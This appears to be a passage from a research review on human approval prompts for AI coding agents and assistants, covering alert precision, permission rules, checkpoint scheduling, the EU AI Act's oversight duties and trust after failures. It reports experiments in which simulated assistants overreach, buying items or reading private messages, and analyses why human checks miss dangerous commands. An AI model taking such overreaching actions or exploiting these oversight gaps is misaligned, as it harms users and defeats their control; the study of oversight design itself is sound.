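Designers still have reason to worry about steps that demand more effort. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load, worsen performance or reduce trust. A company that judges its agent by user satisfaction will be tempted to remove these steps, and if it keeps them, users may look for a way to switch them off. Many Claude Code users have already switched off ordinary prompts, which require only a click. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that having to click something every ten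 seconds defeats the point of being faster.

People accept some interruptions. Salerno and colleagues cite a finding by Zhou and colleagues that 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, when an early mistake could force them to start again. Those checkpoints save users from redoing work the same day. A reasoning probe usually helps by preventing an accident, so the user notices the delay but not the benefit. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike designs that reduce overreliance, but they don't explain how to persuade people to keep them.

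### What practitioners say they do

Salerno and colleagues' survey gives some idea of how much effort people already make. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher.

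Some 22.4% refuse to give blanket permission and want the agent to ask each time. Asking each time keeps the decision with the person, but the figure doesn't show how much thought people give each request.

People already seem to save their effort for requests that look dangerous, much as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. More than half (56.1%) would never give an agent root access, which is full control of the computer. But this habit can miss dangerous requests that look routine, such as `make clean`.

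These figures are all self-reports from volunteers, many of them recruited through professional contacts and social media, and the researchers didn't watch anyone answer a prompt. People may also overrate their understanding. In the full survey of 115, 73.0% claimed to understand fully how agents behave, while almost half of the 18 interviewees said they understood only partly or not at all. Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, were different people, so their results don't show that the survey respondents exaggerated. Those results are still a reason not to treat people's reports of being careful as a measure of how often they catch dangerous commands.

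Deadlines can also keep people from making the effort they intended to make. One interviewee said that with three hours left to deliver something, he would test that the code worked and ship it without reading any of it. Someone in that position would probably give a reasoning probe the shortest answer that would pass.

### What the EU AI Act will require

For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require oversight whether or not users like it. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

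- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

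These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and credit. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that an amendment postponed this to 2 December 2027, and the European Commission gives the same date. For high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties begin on 2 August 2028, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives as the expected date of the full roll-out.

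A coding agent tidying up a project would not normally count as high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action or write down a reason. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is less demanding than requiring a design that makes them resist it. Awareness alone may have little effect. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases did.

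Compliance will also be hard to judge. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that clear standards are still hard to set, both for when oversight is effective and for when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. Without such standards, a company might meet the requirement with a training course and a signed record, even if no one's decisions improve.

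### When effort produces understanding

A classic way to make operators pay attention to a steady process was to have them keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A box for users' reasons could fail in the same way, because users might type "looks fine" or paste in the agent's own explanation.

The wording of the question probably matters. People can answer "Why do you approve this?" without learning anything. To answer "Which folders will this command delete?", they have to open the Makefile. But if the prompt already lists the folders, they can just copy the list, so it would be better to ask whether any of those folders holds work they can't replace.

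People also need the means to find the answer. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, everyone could see the meal and knew something about food, so a pause let them use what they knew. A 30-second pause before approving `make clean` gives someone who hasn't opened the Makefile nothing more to think about. People can also put effort into the wrong checks, as participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did when they ran tests that missed the defects. More effort is therefore a poor substitute for a prompt that shows what an action will do.

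The user's answer should also be able to change what happens next. If a user's reason goes into a record that nobody reads, writing it well makes no difference unless the act of writing changes the user's mind. A tool could instead check the answer against what the command will do. If the user writes that "clean" should remove only `build/`, the tool could compare that with the Makefile and stop the command if it would also delete `src/`. This would still fail if the user wrote something too vague to check.

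Probes also have to be rare. If every prompt carried the same probe, people would probably learn a stock answer, much as they learned to accept licence screens. Varying the question might slow this down, but a user who sees probes thirty times a day will still learn how little effort it takes to get past one.

No one has yet directly tested Mitchell and colleagues' probe on approval prompts. Wu and colleagues' pairs of dangerous and safe tasks would suit such a test. If the probe made people refuse both versions more often, it would only have made them more cautious.

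## Why infrequent requests can still lose users' confidence

Removing most needless requests may not be enough to make people read and trust the rest, although supporters of less frequent requests expect it to be. Even a tool that interrupts its user once a day may still need fixing. A rare alert can still be wrong nearly every time, people approve most dangerous commands even early in a session, and in one experiment people preferred the design that asked them more often.

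### Rare alerts that are nearly always wrong

Alert precision depends on how common problems are as well as how good the checker is. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful. An automated checker catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
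| Not flagged | 1 | about 9,890 | about 9,891 |

The user sees one alert for every 92 actions, which few people would call excessive. But only 9 of the 109 alerts are real, a precision of about 8%. In general,

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of actions that are harmful, s is the checker's catch rate, and f is the share of harmless actions that it wrongly flags. A better catch rate hardly helps, since a checker that caught all 10 harmful actions would still have a precision of only 9%. For half of the alerts to be real, it would have to flag no more than about one harmless action in 1,100.

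If the agent takes 92 actions a day, the user gets one alert a day and a real one about every 12 days. The first ten alerts have a 42% chance of all being false. A user who has checked ten alerts and found nothing can reasonably expect nothing from the eleventh, and that expectation has little to do with fatigue.

Showing fewer alerts doesn't necessarily make a larger share of them correct. If the tool showed the user a random half of them, there would be one alert per 184 actions, and 11 in 12 would still be false. To raise the share that are correct, the designer has to remove mostly false alarms. This usually means raising the checker's threshold for flagging an action, which also makes it miss more real problems. Ugarov et al. (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, point out that designers have had no guidance on where to set this threshold, beyond an assumption that people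 mind false alarms and missed problems equally.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) described the same problem in cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Because sensors are imperfect and crashes are rare, a device that warns of an impending crash can detect nearly every real danger and still be wrong most times it sounds. The driver cares about how likely a crash is once the alarm has sounded. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that this probability is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds.

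### How people respond to unreliable alarms

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of people responded to alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be real. If they expected a quarter to be real, they responded to about a quarter. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

Someone who behaved this way with the checker above would look into about 9 of its 109 alerts and, on average, stop fewer than one of the ten harmful actions, even though the checker flags nine of them.

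That strategy feels reasonable, but it is a poor one. Suppose again that a harmful action takes 120 minutes to repair, that looking into an alert takes a minute, and that a person who looks catches 90% of the real problems. An alert with a precision of 8.3% then saves an average of 0.083 × 0.9 × 120, or about 9 minutes of repair, for one minute of attention. The user should look into every alert, even though 11 of every 12 will waste their time. But they notice each wasted minute, and the saving comes all at once, every couple of weeks, when they catch a real problem.

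Other researchers call the same reaction the cry-wolf effect, a term that *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) credits to work by Breznitz in 1983. After many false alarms, people may ignore the system's advice altogether. The paper also cites Sorkin and Woods, who showed in 1985 that a person using an automated detector may outperform a person working alone only if the detector's false alarm rate is fairly low. An unreliable checker may therefore interrupt people without making them any better at finding problems.

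These are mainly experiments with operators and alarms. An approval prompt differs from an alarm because the agent waits for an answer. A user can't ignore the prompt, but they can click "allow" without looking, which has the same result as ignoring an alarm.

False alarms may also differ in how much harm they do. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007), a driving-simulator study, distinguished two kinds. Some alarms go off at random, and the driver can't work out why. Others go off in situations that the software classified as hazardous but the driver did not, such as a car braking some way ahead. The driver may find these unnecessary but can at least see what set them off. If a coding agent's checker flags a command to delete `build/`, the user can understand the caution even if the folder is disposable. If it flags a command that merely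 lists files, the user learns that the checker is unreliable. Both count as false alarms when calculating precision, so the 8% figure may hide a large difference in how people feel about them.

### Whether doctors are right to dismiss alerts

If most alerts are false, most overrides are correct. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies to find out how often overrides of prescribing alerts are justified. In the studies that judged appropriateness, pharmacists or doctors typically reviewed patients' charts and used written criteria to assess each override.

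The share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% and depended heavily on the kind of alert.

| Kind of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63.4% to 100% |
| Excessive dose | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Drug interaction | 0% to 95% |
| Kidney function | 27% to 87.5% |
| Older patients | 14.3% to 57% |

The studies used different criteria in different hospitals, so much of the spread may come from the methods. A comparison within one study avoids that problem. In a study by Nanji and colleagues that the review includes, doctors treating outpatients overrode allergy alerts and kidney-function alerts at nearly the same rate (77% and 78%). Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. If the alerts that doctors accepted were all sound, about 71% of the allergy alerts were false alarms, compared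 with about 9% of the kidney alerts.

This differs from what we would expect from Bliss and colleagues' result if doctors judged each kind of alert on its own record. They may instead have responded to the alert system's overall reputation, so that poor allergy alerts made the kidney alerts less credible. Or they may have disagreed with the reviewers about kidney doses. If the first explanation is right, a few good alerts could lose doctors' trust when they appear among many poor ones.

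Inappropriate overrides are also associated with more harm. Poly and colleagues describe an intensive care study by Wong and colleagues that found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The patients in the two groups may have differed in other ways. Another weakness is that reviewers often judged an override appropriate when the doctor's reason was "will monitor", although the studies did not confirm that the doctor knew of the danger or monitored the patient.

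Precision can also be low because the software doesn't look up relevant information. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 allergy alerts from one year at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. The prescribed drug was the same as the one in the patient's allergy record in only 9.7% of alerts, and the rest concerned a related drug. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52% they had received it after the hospital recorded the allergy.

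The hospital's records therefore already contained the information that made many of these alerts pointless. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of them, though they say the safety of doing so still needs testing. They also acknowledge that prescribers may have been dismissing nearly every alert automatically. The override rate supports this, because it was 98.5% for alerts about life-threatening reactions, almost the same as for mild ones. Doctors at the hospital also said they often expected a false alarm and picked a meaningless reason to get past the alert.

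Checking the patient's drug history would make allergy alerts both rarer and more often right, so in hospitals it is hard to tell how much of the distrust comes from the number of alerts and how much from their quality. The same problem affects the New York study by Ancker and colleagues, in which clinicians accepted fewer reminders both when they got more of them and when more were repeats.

### Most dangerous commands pass early in the session

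Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers gives another estimate of how much repetition contributes to the problem. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands overall and about 83% early in a session, before most of the decline in their catch rate.

If every tester had stayed as alert as the early group, they would have refused about 179 of the 1,053 dangerous commands instead of 143. The decline therefore accounts for about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. By this estimate, a tool that always kept its users as alert as testers early in a session would still let five out of six dangerous commands through.

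The calculation suggests, but doesn't prove, that most of the failure has a cause other than frequency, such as poor information or a person focused on their own work. Anthropic does not say how many prompts a tester could have answered and still count as early. If people stop reading after the second or third prompt, as brain scans of people viewing security warnings suggest they might, the early group had already lost much of its attention. The testers may also have arrived with habits formed by frequent prompts in other software, in which case frequency would be to blame after all.

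The average also understates the effect of repetition on heavy users. For someone who answers 50 or more prompts a day, the fall to about 5% removes most of the little protection they had.

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* supports the idea that attention to the task matters more than the number of requests. It reports on 40,000 plays of a game in which people judge whether an agent's command is safe. The players were looking for threats and still missed about a third, but that is far better than the testers, who missed five in six. The players chose to take part and judged different commands from the testers, so the gap has more than one possible cause.

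The game's author also blames missing context for some of the disputed answers. One command read `.zshrc`, a file of personal settings for the command line. The command exposes a secret for the many people who keep passwords for online services in that file, but it is less risky for people who keep them elsewhere. A player who sees only the command can't know which case applies, even if they have judged only a few commands.

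In Hossain and colleagues' experiment with four approval screens, people approved more than twice as many violations with the sparsest screen as with the fullest. Everyone had just 12 requests, so the number of requests can't explain the difference.

### Fewer prompts, more overreach

A direct test would cut the number of prompts and see whether people judged the remaining ones better. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) came close to this. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, a trip to the airport and similar errands. The assistant took 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

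One group had to allow or deny every action. In the second, a language model allowed 8 of the required actions and sent the remaining 10 actions, including all the overreach, to the participant. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these kinds and ran automatically.

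| | Prompt for every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts that showed overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules cut prompts by about 40%, but more overreach got through. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 when the assistant asked. The other 15 ran under "allow" rules they had set in advance.

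They had that many requests to approve because they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. "Ask" only postpones the decision, though it looks like a cautious middle option. The clearest example is private information. Both actions that involved it were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without interfering with any task. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never". The 23 who chose "ask" then approved 32 of the 46 requests they received.

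Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant had said the assistant should never do something, and their "ask" rule later led it to request approval for that kind of overreach. Participants approved 24 of these requests.

The rules did not reliably save time either. On average, this group spent 13 seconds less than the group that approved everything, but the 95% interval runs from 46 seconds less to 21 seconds more. Judging from the published totals, writing the rules probably took about half a minute, which offset most of the time saved on prompts. People write their rules once, so Yan expects the saving to grow with longer use.

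Comparing the 66.8% with the 40.3% isn't a fair way to measure how the rules affected people's judgement, because the group without rules saw all seven overreach actions, while the group with rules saw only those that their own "ask" rules sent to them. Someone who wrote "never" for private information was probably one of the more cautious participants, but the system blocked those actions without asking, so their refusals don't appear in the 66.8%. The people who were still asked may have been readier to approve.

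That kind of selection can't explain everything, though. Across all overreach actions, including those that ran or stopped without a prompt, 60% went ahead in the rules group, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve everything. Yan had to recruit extra people for the rules group alone after the first random assignment, but they did not create the gap, because the rules group also blocked 25 percentage points less overreach in the original random sample. The design as a whole therefore seems to have protected people less. The study can't show whether the cause was the rules, the later timing of the decisions, or a feeling that having written rules made the remaining requests safe.

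Comparing the two groups that wrote no rules tests the effect of frequency more cleanly. Participants were assigned at random, and both groups saw all seven overreach actions, but one group had 18 prompts and the other had 10. If fewer prompts sharpen people's judgement, the group with 10 should have refused more of the overreach. It also had more reason to be suspicious, because its participants knew that the assistant would ask only about actions it was unsure of, and 70% of the prompts they saw did show overreach. Yet they approved 46.1% of the overreach, compared with 40.3% in the group with 18 prompts. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent puts their approval rate anywhere from 3 points lower to 14 points higher than the other group's, so the difference could easily be chance. Still, the result shows no sign of the improvement that supporters of fewer requests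 expect.

This is still a weak test of fatigue. The session lasted about 11 minutes, which may be too short for anyone to tire of 18 prompts or to learn that 10 of them are usually worth reading. Participants' own money and messages were not at risk. Some of the overreach was also mild, such as a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved and many people would probably welcome.

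All three groups reported feeling well in control, including the group whose design blocked the least overreach, and Yan found no reliable difference between their ratings.

### Where to place the checks in a long task

People can also resent a request because it comes too late to be useful. Zhou and colleagues watched eight people use agents that worked through a whole task and asked for confirmation only at the end. Seven disliked this. They often discovered at the end that the agent had gone wrong near the beginning, and then had to find the mistake and wait while it repeated most of the work. But one of them said that checking every step would be no better than doing the task alone.

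Most participants first checked whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they went through the steps from the start to find the first wrong one, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid that step and everything after it. The researchers built a model that places checkpoints to minimize the expected total time these stages take.

Say the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next checkpoint comes after step j. Let C be the time to confirm a result, D the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, F the time to explain the fix, and R the time the agent needs to redo one step. With these costs the same for every step, the expected time from step i to the end of the task is

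T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i) × D + F + (j − m + 1) × R + V(m − 1)]

The user always spends C at the checkpoint. If there has been no error, the task continues from step j, and V(j) is the shortest expected time from there. The sum covers each step m, from i + 1 to j, where the first error could be. If the first error is at step m, the user inspects every step from i + 1 to m, explains the fix, and waits for the agent to redo steps m to j. Only the steps before m count as confirmed, so the task continues from m − 1. If each step has the same chance p of being right, the chance of no error is p^(j − i), and the chance that the first error is at step m is p^(m − i − 1) × (1 − p).

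The last step always has a check. The program starts there and works backwards, finding the best next checkpoint from each earlier step. F doesn't affect the choice, because someone has to correct each error wherever the checks are.

In a simplified case, a task has eight steps and at most one error, which is equally likely at any step and is fixed on the first try. Confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3, and redoing one takes 20. With a single check at the end, an error means inspecting 4.5 steps and redoing 4.5 on average, which takes 103.5 seconds. With an extra check after step 4, the averages drop to 2.5 steps each, or 57.5 seconds. The extra check reduces the average correction time by 46 seconds if there is an error, but it always takes 10 seconds to confirm. It therefore saves time on average if the chance of an error is above 10/46, or about 22%.

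If the agent gets each step right 87.5% of the time, the chance that something goes wrong in eight steps is about 66%, and the extra check saves about 20 seconds on average. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, the chance is about 8%, and the check wastes about 6 seconds. Zhou and colleagues' simulations of a 16-step task also show that the best schedule contains fewer checks as agents improve. At 70% accuracy or below, their model puts a checkpoint after nearly every step, and at 99% only the final one remains.

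The researchers then tested the model on 48 people from a university community. The participants monitored simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image or played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Everyone tried both the model's checkpoints and a single check at the end. Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the checkpoints, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds with the single check. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the checkpoints, 7 preferred the single check, and 2 had no preference. Most (77%) disagreed that the checkpoints disrupted their work.

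These people preferred being asked more often, but the time saved depended on when the agent went wrong. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle. They added 4.5% when it came late. Each confirmation also took 38% less time than a single confirmation at the end, because the user reviewed only the steps since the last checkpoint.

The setting favoured the checkpoints. Six of the seven tasks that each person monitored contained an error, so people rarely stopped for nothing. They had no other work to do while they waited for the agent, whereas someone doing their own work would have to find their place again after each checkpoint. The experiment compared the checkpoints with a single check at the end, so it doesn't show that people would prefer the model's schedule to another set of checkpoints.

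The model also assumes that a person who checks a result can always tell whether it's right. In the eight-person study, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Missing an error at a checkpoint could be worse than having no checkpoint, because the model then treats the earlier steps as safe and won't send the user back to them. The model also counts only time, so it can't represent the harm of a deleted file or a message sent to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before any high-stakes action, however accurate the agent is.

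The number of checks still matters in their work. They simulated schedules that placed checks at random. Total time was high with very few checks, fell to a minimum as checks were added, and rose again with very many. The model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which had the same number of checks. Most of the time saved therefore came from having about the right number, and following the general advice to ask less often would have made these tasks slower.

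### What makes a request welcome

Of the features that may matter independently of the number of requests, precision has the best support. People respond to alarms about as often as they expect them to be true, and Zhou and colleagues' participants welcomed checks in tasks where there was nearly always something to find. But precision seems to affect people through their experience of the requests. Yan's participants knew that the assistant would ask only about doubtful actions, but this did not make them noticeably more careful.

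Timing matters most in long tasks, where an early check can save many steps of repeated work. The user notices that benefit within minutes, unlike the benefit of an alert that prevents an accident.

A welcome request also tends to settle a question so that it doesn't come up again. When a user confirms a checkpoint, they don't have to recheck the steps before it, so the next check is shorter. At the Alabama hospital, by contrast, patients who triggered alerts averaged 11 each in a year, often for drugs they had already taken safely, and overriding an alert did not prevent it from recurring. Yan's "ask" rules had a similar fault, since people took the trouble to write a rule and still had to make the decision. Yan suggests that a tool could learn from repeated answers and propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one particular person.

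People also need to see the reason for a request. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study considered shopping trivial and expected few checks, although agents often got it wrong. The study's model scheduled frequent checks because of the real error rate, and the researchers warn that such checks may feel disruptive to someone who doesn't know about the errors. Lees and Lee's distinction between unexplained alarms and merely unnecessary ones also suggests that seeing the reason matters. The evidence for this feature is weaker than for precision or timing, because neither experiment varied only the reason for asking.

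No experiment here has varied the number of alerts and their precision separately over weeks of real use. Researchers could give four groups either one or ten alerts a day, with either 8% or half of the alerts real. If frequency is the main problem, both groups that get one alert a day should keep reading them, but if precision is, the group with 8% precision should give up even at one a day. The researchers would also have to plant harmful actions and measure how many of them people caught, because Yan's participants felt in control of a design that let most of the overreach through.

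## How poorly explained decisions affect trust after a bad outcome

A single approval that goes wrong may also cost a system its users' confidence. The argument has four steps:

1. A person approves an action without understanding what it will do.
2. The action does harm.
3. Looking back, the person can't tell whether anyone could have foreseen the harm.
4. They stop trusting the system, and stop trusting its requests as well.

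A user who approves `make clean && make` and loses the `src/` folder remembers only a familiar command and a button. The agent may have been careless, the project may have had an odd Makefile that nobody would have thought to open, or the user may have missed something obvious. Without knowing which, the user has little basis for judging the next command. If this argument is right, one bad outcome could damage trust as much as dozens of needless prompts, which would help explain why rare requests fail too.

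There is good evidence for the first step. For instance, people using the sparsest of Hossain and colleagues' four screens approved more than half of the violations. But no published experiment seems to follow people through all four steps with an AI agent, or to compare an explanation given before a failure with the same one given afterwards. Yan's participants approved a lot of overreach, but Yan did not measure their trust in the assistant after a failure. Evidence for the later steps has to come from other settings, such as forecasting and course grades.

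### Judging a decision by its result

Hindsight complicates the third step. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked undergraduates to rate decisions made under uncertainty. In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but 8% of patients died from it. The operation succeeded in one version of the case, and the man died in the other. Students rated the decision worse when he died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

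People tend to judge a decision more harshly when it turns out badly, which psychologists call outcome bias. It appeared in all five of Baron and Hershey's studies, which covered medical decisions and gambles. Depending on the study, a bad result made students think less of the reasoning, think the decision-maker less competent, or become less willing to let that person decide for them. That willingness is close to what a user considers when deciding whether to let an agent continue. Results affected the students' ratings even though, when asked, students said they shouldn't.

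These students had all the information that the decision-maker had. A full explanation therefore doesn't stop people from holding a bad result against the decision-maker, and users would probably lose some trust in an agent even after a perfectly clear request. The argument has to be the narrower one that people lose more trust, or lose it less sensibly, when the request was unclear.

"Sensibly" can have a fairly exact meaning here. Warranted trust is trust that matches how reliable a system is, and probability theory shows how it should change after a failure. As an illustration, suppose a user thinks a new agent is equally likely to be careful, damaging something in 1 of every 100 actions, or careless, damaging something in 5. Its first action goes wrong. The chance that it is careless is now

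(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 83%

Then the user learns the cause. If it was a failing disk, which is equally likely with either kind of agent, the accident is no evidence of carelessness, and the chance that the agent is careless goes back to 50%. But the agent may have read in the Makefile that "clean" deletes `src/` and run the command anyway. If a careless agent does that twenty times as often as a careful one, the chance rises to 95%.

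Someone who never learns the cause stays at 83%, and so trusts the system too little in the first case and too much in the second. A missing explanation can therefore leave people overtrusting a bad system as well as undertrusting a good one.

### After people see a system fail

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) gives the most direct evidence for the fourth step. In three studies, Cameron University students used an automated aid to help them judge whether slides of terrain at the US Army post at Fort Sill contained a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err. Students who had the explanation trusted and relied on the aid more.

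The explanation covered why the aid might go wrong in general, so people apparently didn't need each mistake explained. A designer could copy this with little effort. In a prompt for `make clean`, the agent might state that it has not checked what "clean" deletes in this project. That would give the user a reason to open the Makefile beforehand and, if they didn't, a way to make sense of the loss afterwards. However, Dzindolet and colleagues' students were taking advice about a picture, not authorising an action, and nobody lost any work when the aid was wrong.

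Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found a similar reaction to errors in *Algorithm Aversion*. In five studies, people chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts, including errors, were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. The studies did not vary how well the errors were explained, so they show that distrust can follow a visible failure but not that poor explanation causes it.

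Giving up on an agent after one error is often an overreaction, as the earlier illustration shows. Suppose the agent that may be careful or careless completes 99 actions without damage and then fails on the hundredth. The 99 successes lower the chance that it is careless to under 2%, and the failure raises it to about 8%. The user should be somewhat more wary, but the long record still counts for much more than the accident. This holds only if the hundredth action was like the other 99, and users often can't tell whether it was.

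In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers tried to reduce the effect. People chose between an imperfect model's forecasts of students' test scores and their own. They were much more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even by only a few percentile points. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and forecast more accurately, because people's own forecasts were generally worse than the model's.

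An approval prompt gives people this kind of slight control, so it may make them more comfortable with an imperfect agent. The comfort doesn't depend on the prompt catching anything, since Yan's participants felt just as much in control with the least protective design. In the forecasting studies, feeling in control was useful because it led people to use a better forecast. With an agent, the same feeling may lead them to approve actions they haven't understood.

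The fourth step also combines two attitudes that could have opposite effects. Someone who distrusts the agent may read its requests more closely. For example, a programmer who has just lost `src/` might start checking every Makefile. But a person who distrusts the requests, because the last one left out the fact that mattered, has less reason to read them. The experiments on aids and forecasts measured trust in a source of advice and didn't involve separate requests for permission, so they can't show which reaction is more common.

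### Explanations that come with bad news

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested explanations on online learners who had a real stake in the result, because earning a certificate depended on grades from other learners. The idea came from a class in which some students had harsher graders than others. The students were comforted to hear that the instructor would adjust the grades statistically, but became upset again when they saw their original and adjusted grades.

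In the experiment, each learner graded their own essay, and several classmates graded it too. Software then combined the classmates' grades, adjusting for each grader's harshness and accuracy. Kizilcec randomly gave each of 103 learners one of three messages. The first described the grade simply as the one their peers had given. The second explained that a statistical procedure had adjusted it for bias and accuracy. The third added the classmates' raw grades and showed how they led to the final one.

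On the same page, learners rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their classmates to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. A grade counted as disappointing if it was more than two points below the grade the learner had given themselves.

| Message | Trust when the grade was about as expected | Trust when the grade was disappointing |
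|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, procedure and raw grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Learners who were disappointed by their grade trusted the system much less than other learners did when they were shown only the grade. Explaining the grading procedure removed this difference, but also showing the raw grades brought it back.

The published statistics imply that only about 20 disappointed learners saw the shortest message and about 15 saw the longest. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that the procedural message raised disappointed learners' scores by 0.7 points, with a 95% interval that just includes zero, and that adding the raw grades lowered them by 0.95 points, with an interval that just excludes zero. The evidence that the extra detail did harm is therefore slightly stronger than the evidence that the explanation helped. The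 gap between disappointed learners and those with unsurprising grades also narrowed partly because the latter gave scores about half a point lower when they read about the procedure, though this could be chance.

Kizilcec suggests two reasons why the extra detail backfired. It may have confused people, who said they understood the grading less well with the longest message than with the middle one. Or it may have drawn their attention from the fairness of the procedure back to the grade that had upset them.

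A third possibility is that some learners had good reason to complain. Learners who see raw grades can find out that classmates disagreed widely about an essay, or that the adjustment lowered the result. The experiment did not measure whether each final grade was right, so the lower trust may have been a mistake or a fair response to better information. In the four-screen experiment, more evidence helped people judge an agent's actions. A designer who aims only to protect trust after a failure might remove details that people need before approving an action.

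The messages made no clear difference to learners who got roughly the grade they expected. Kizilcec thinks this could explain why earlier studies of transparency had mixed results, since researchers rarely considered whether the system had fallen short of people's expectations. A company that tests its prompts on people for whom everything goes well might see no benefit from an explanation and remove it, and its users would miss it only after something went wrong.

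Much more evidence, from research on fairness in organisations, suggests the same thing. *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reviewed 45 independent samples of people reacting to decisions that affected them. A fair process affected people's reactions more when the outcome was bad than when it was good. People who get what they wanted have little reason to ask how the decision was made.

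In *To Justify or Excuse?*, a meta-analysis of 54 independent samples, Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003) found that explanations made people see decisions as fairer and respond to them better, particularly after unfavourable outcomes. Excuses, in which the decision-maker points to circumstances that left little choice, worked better than justifications, in which the decision-maker accepts responsibility but argues that the decision served a worthwhile purpose. An agent that had deleted `src/` would be making an excuse if it reported that it had no way to read the Makefile, and a justification if it argued that the project needed a thorough clean.

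Most of these people were affected by a decision someone else made, but a user who clicked "allow" took part in the decision and may blame themselves as much as the agent. Being treated well afterward may also matter less to a user who mainly wants to know whether the agent will delete another folder.

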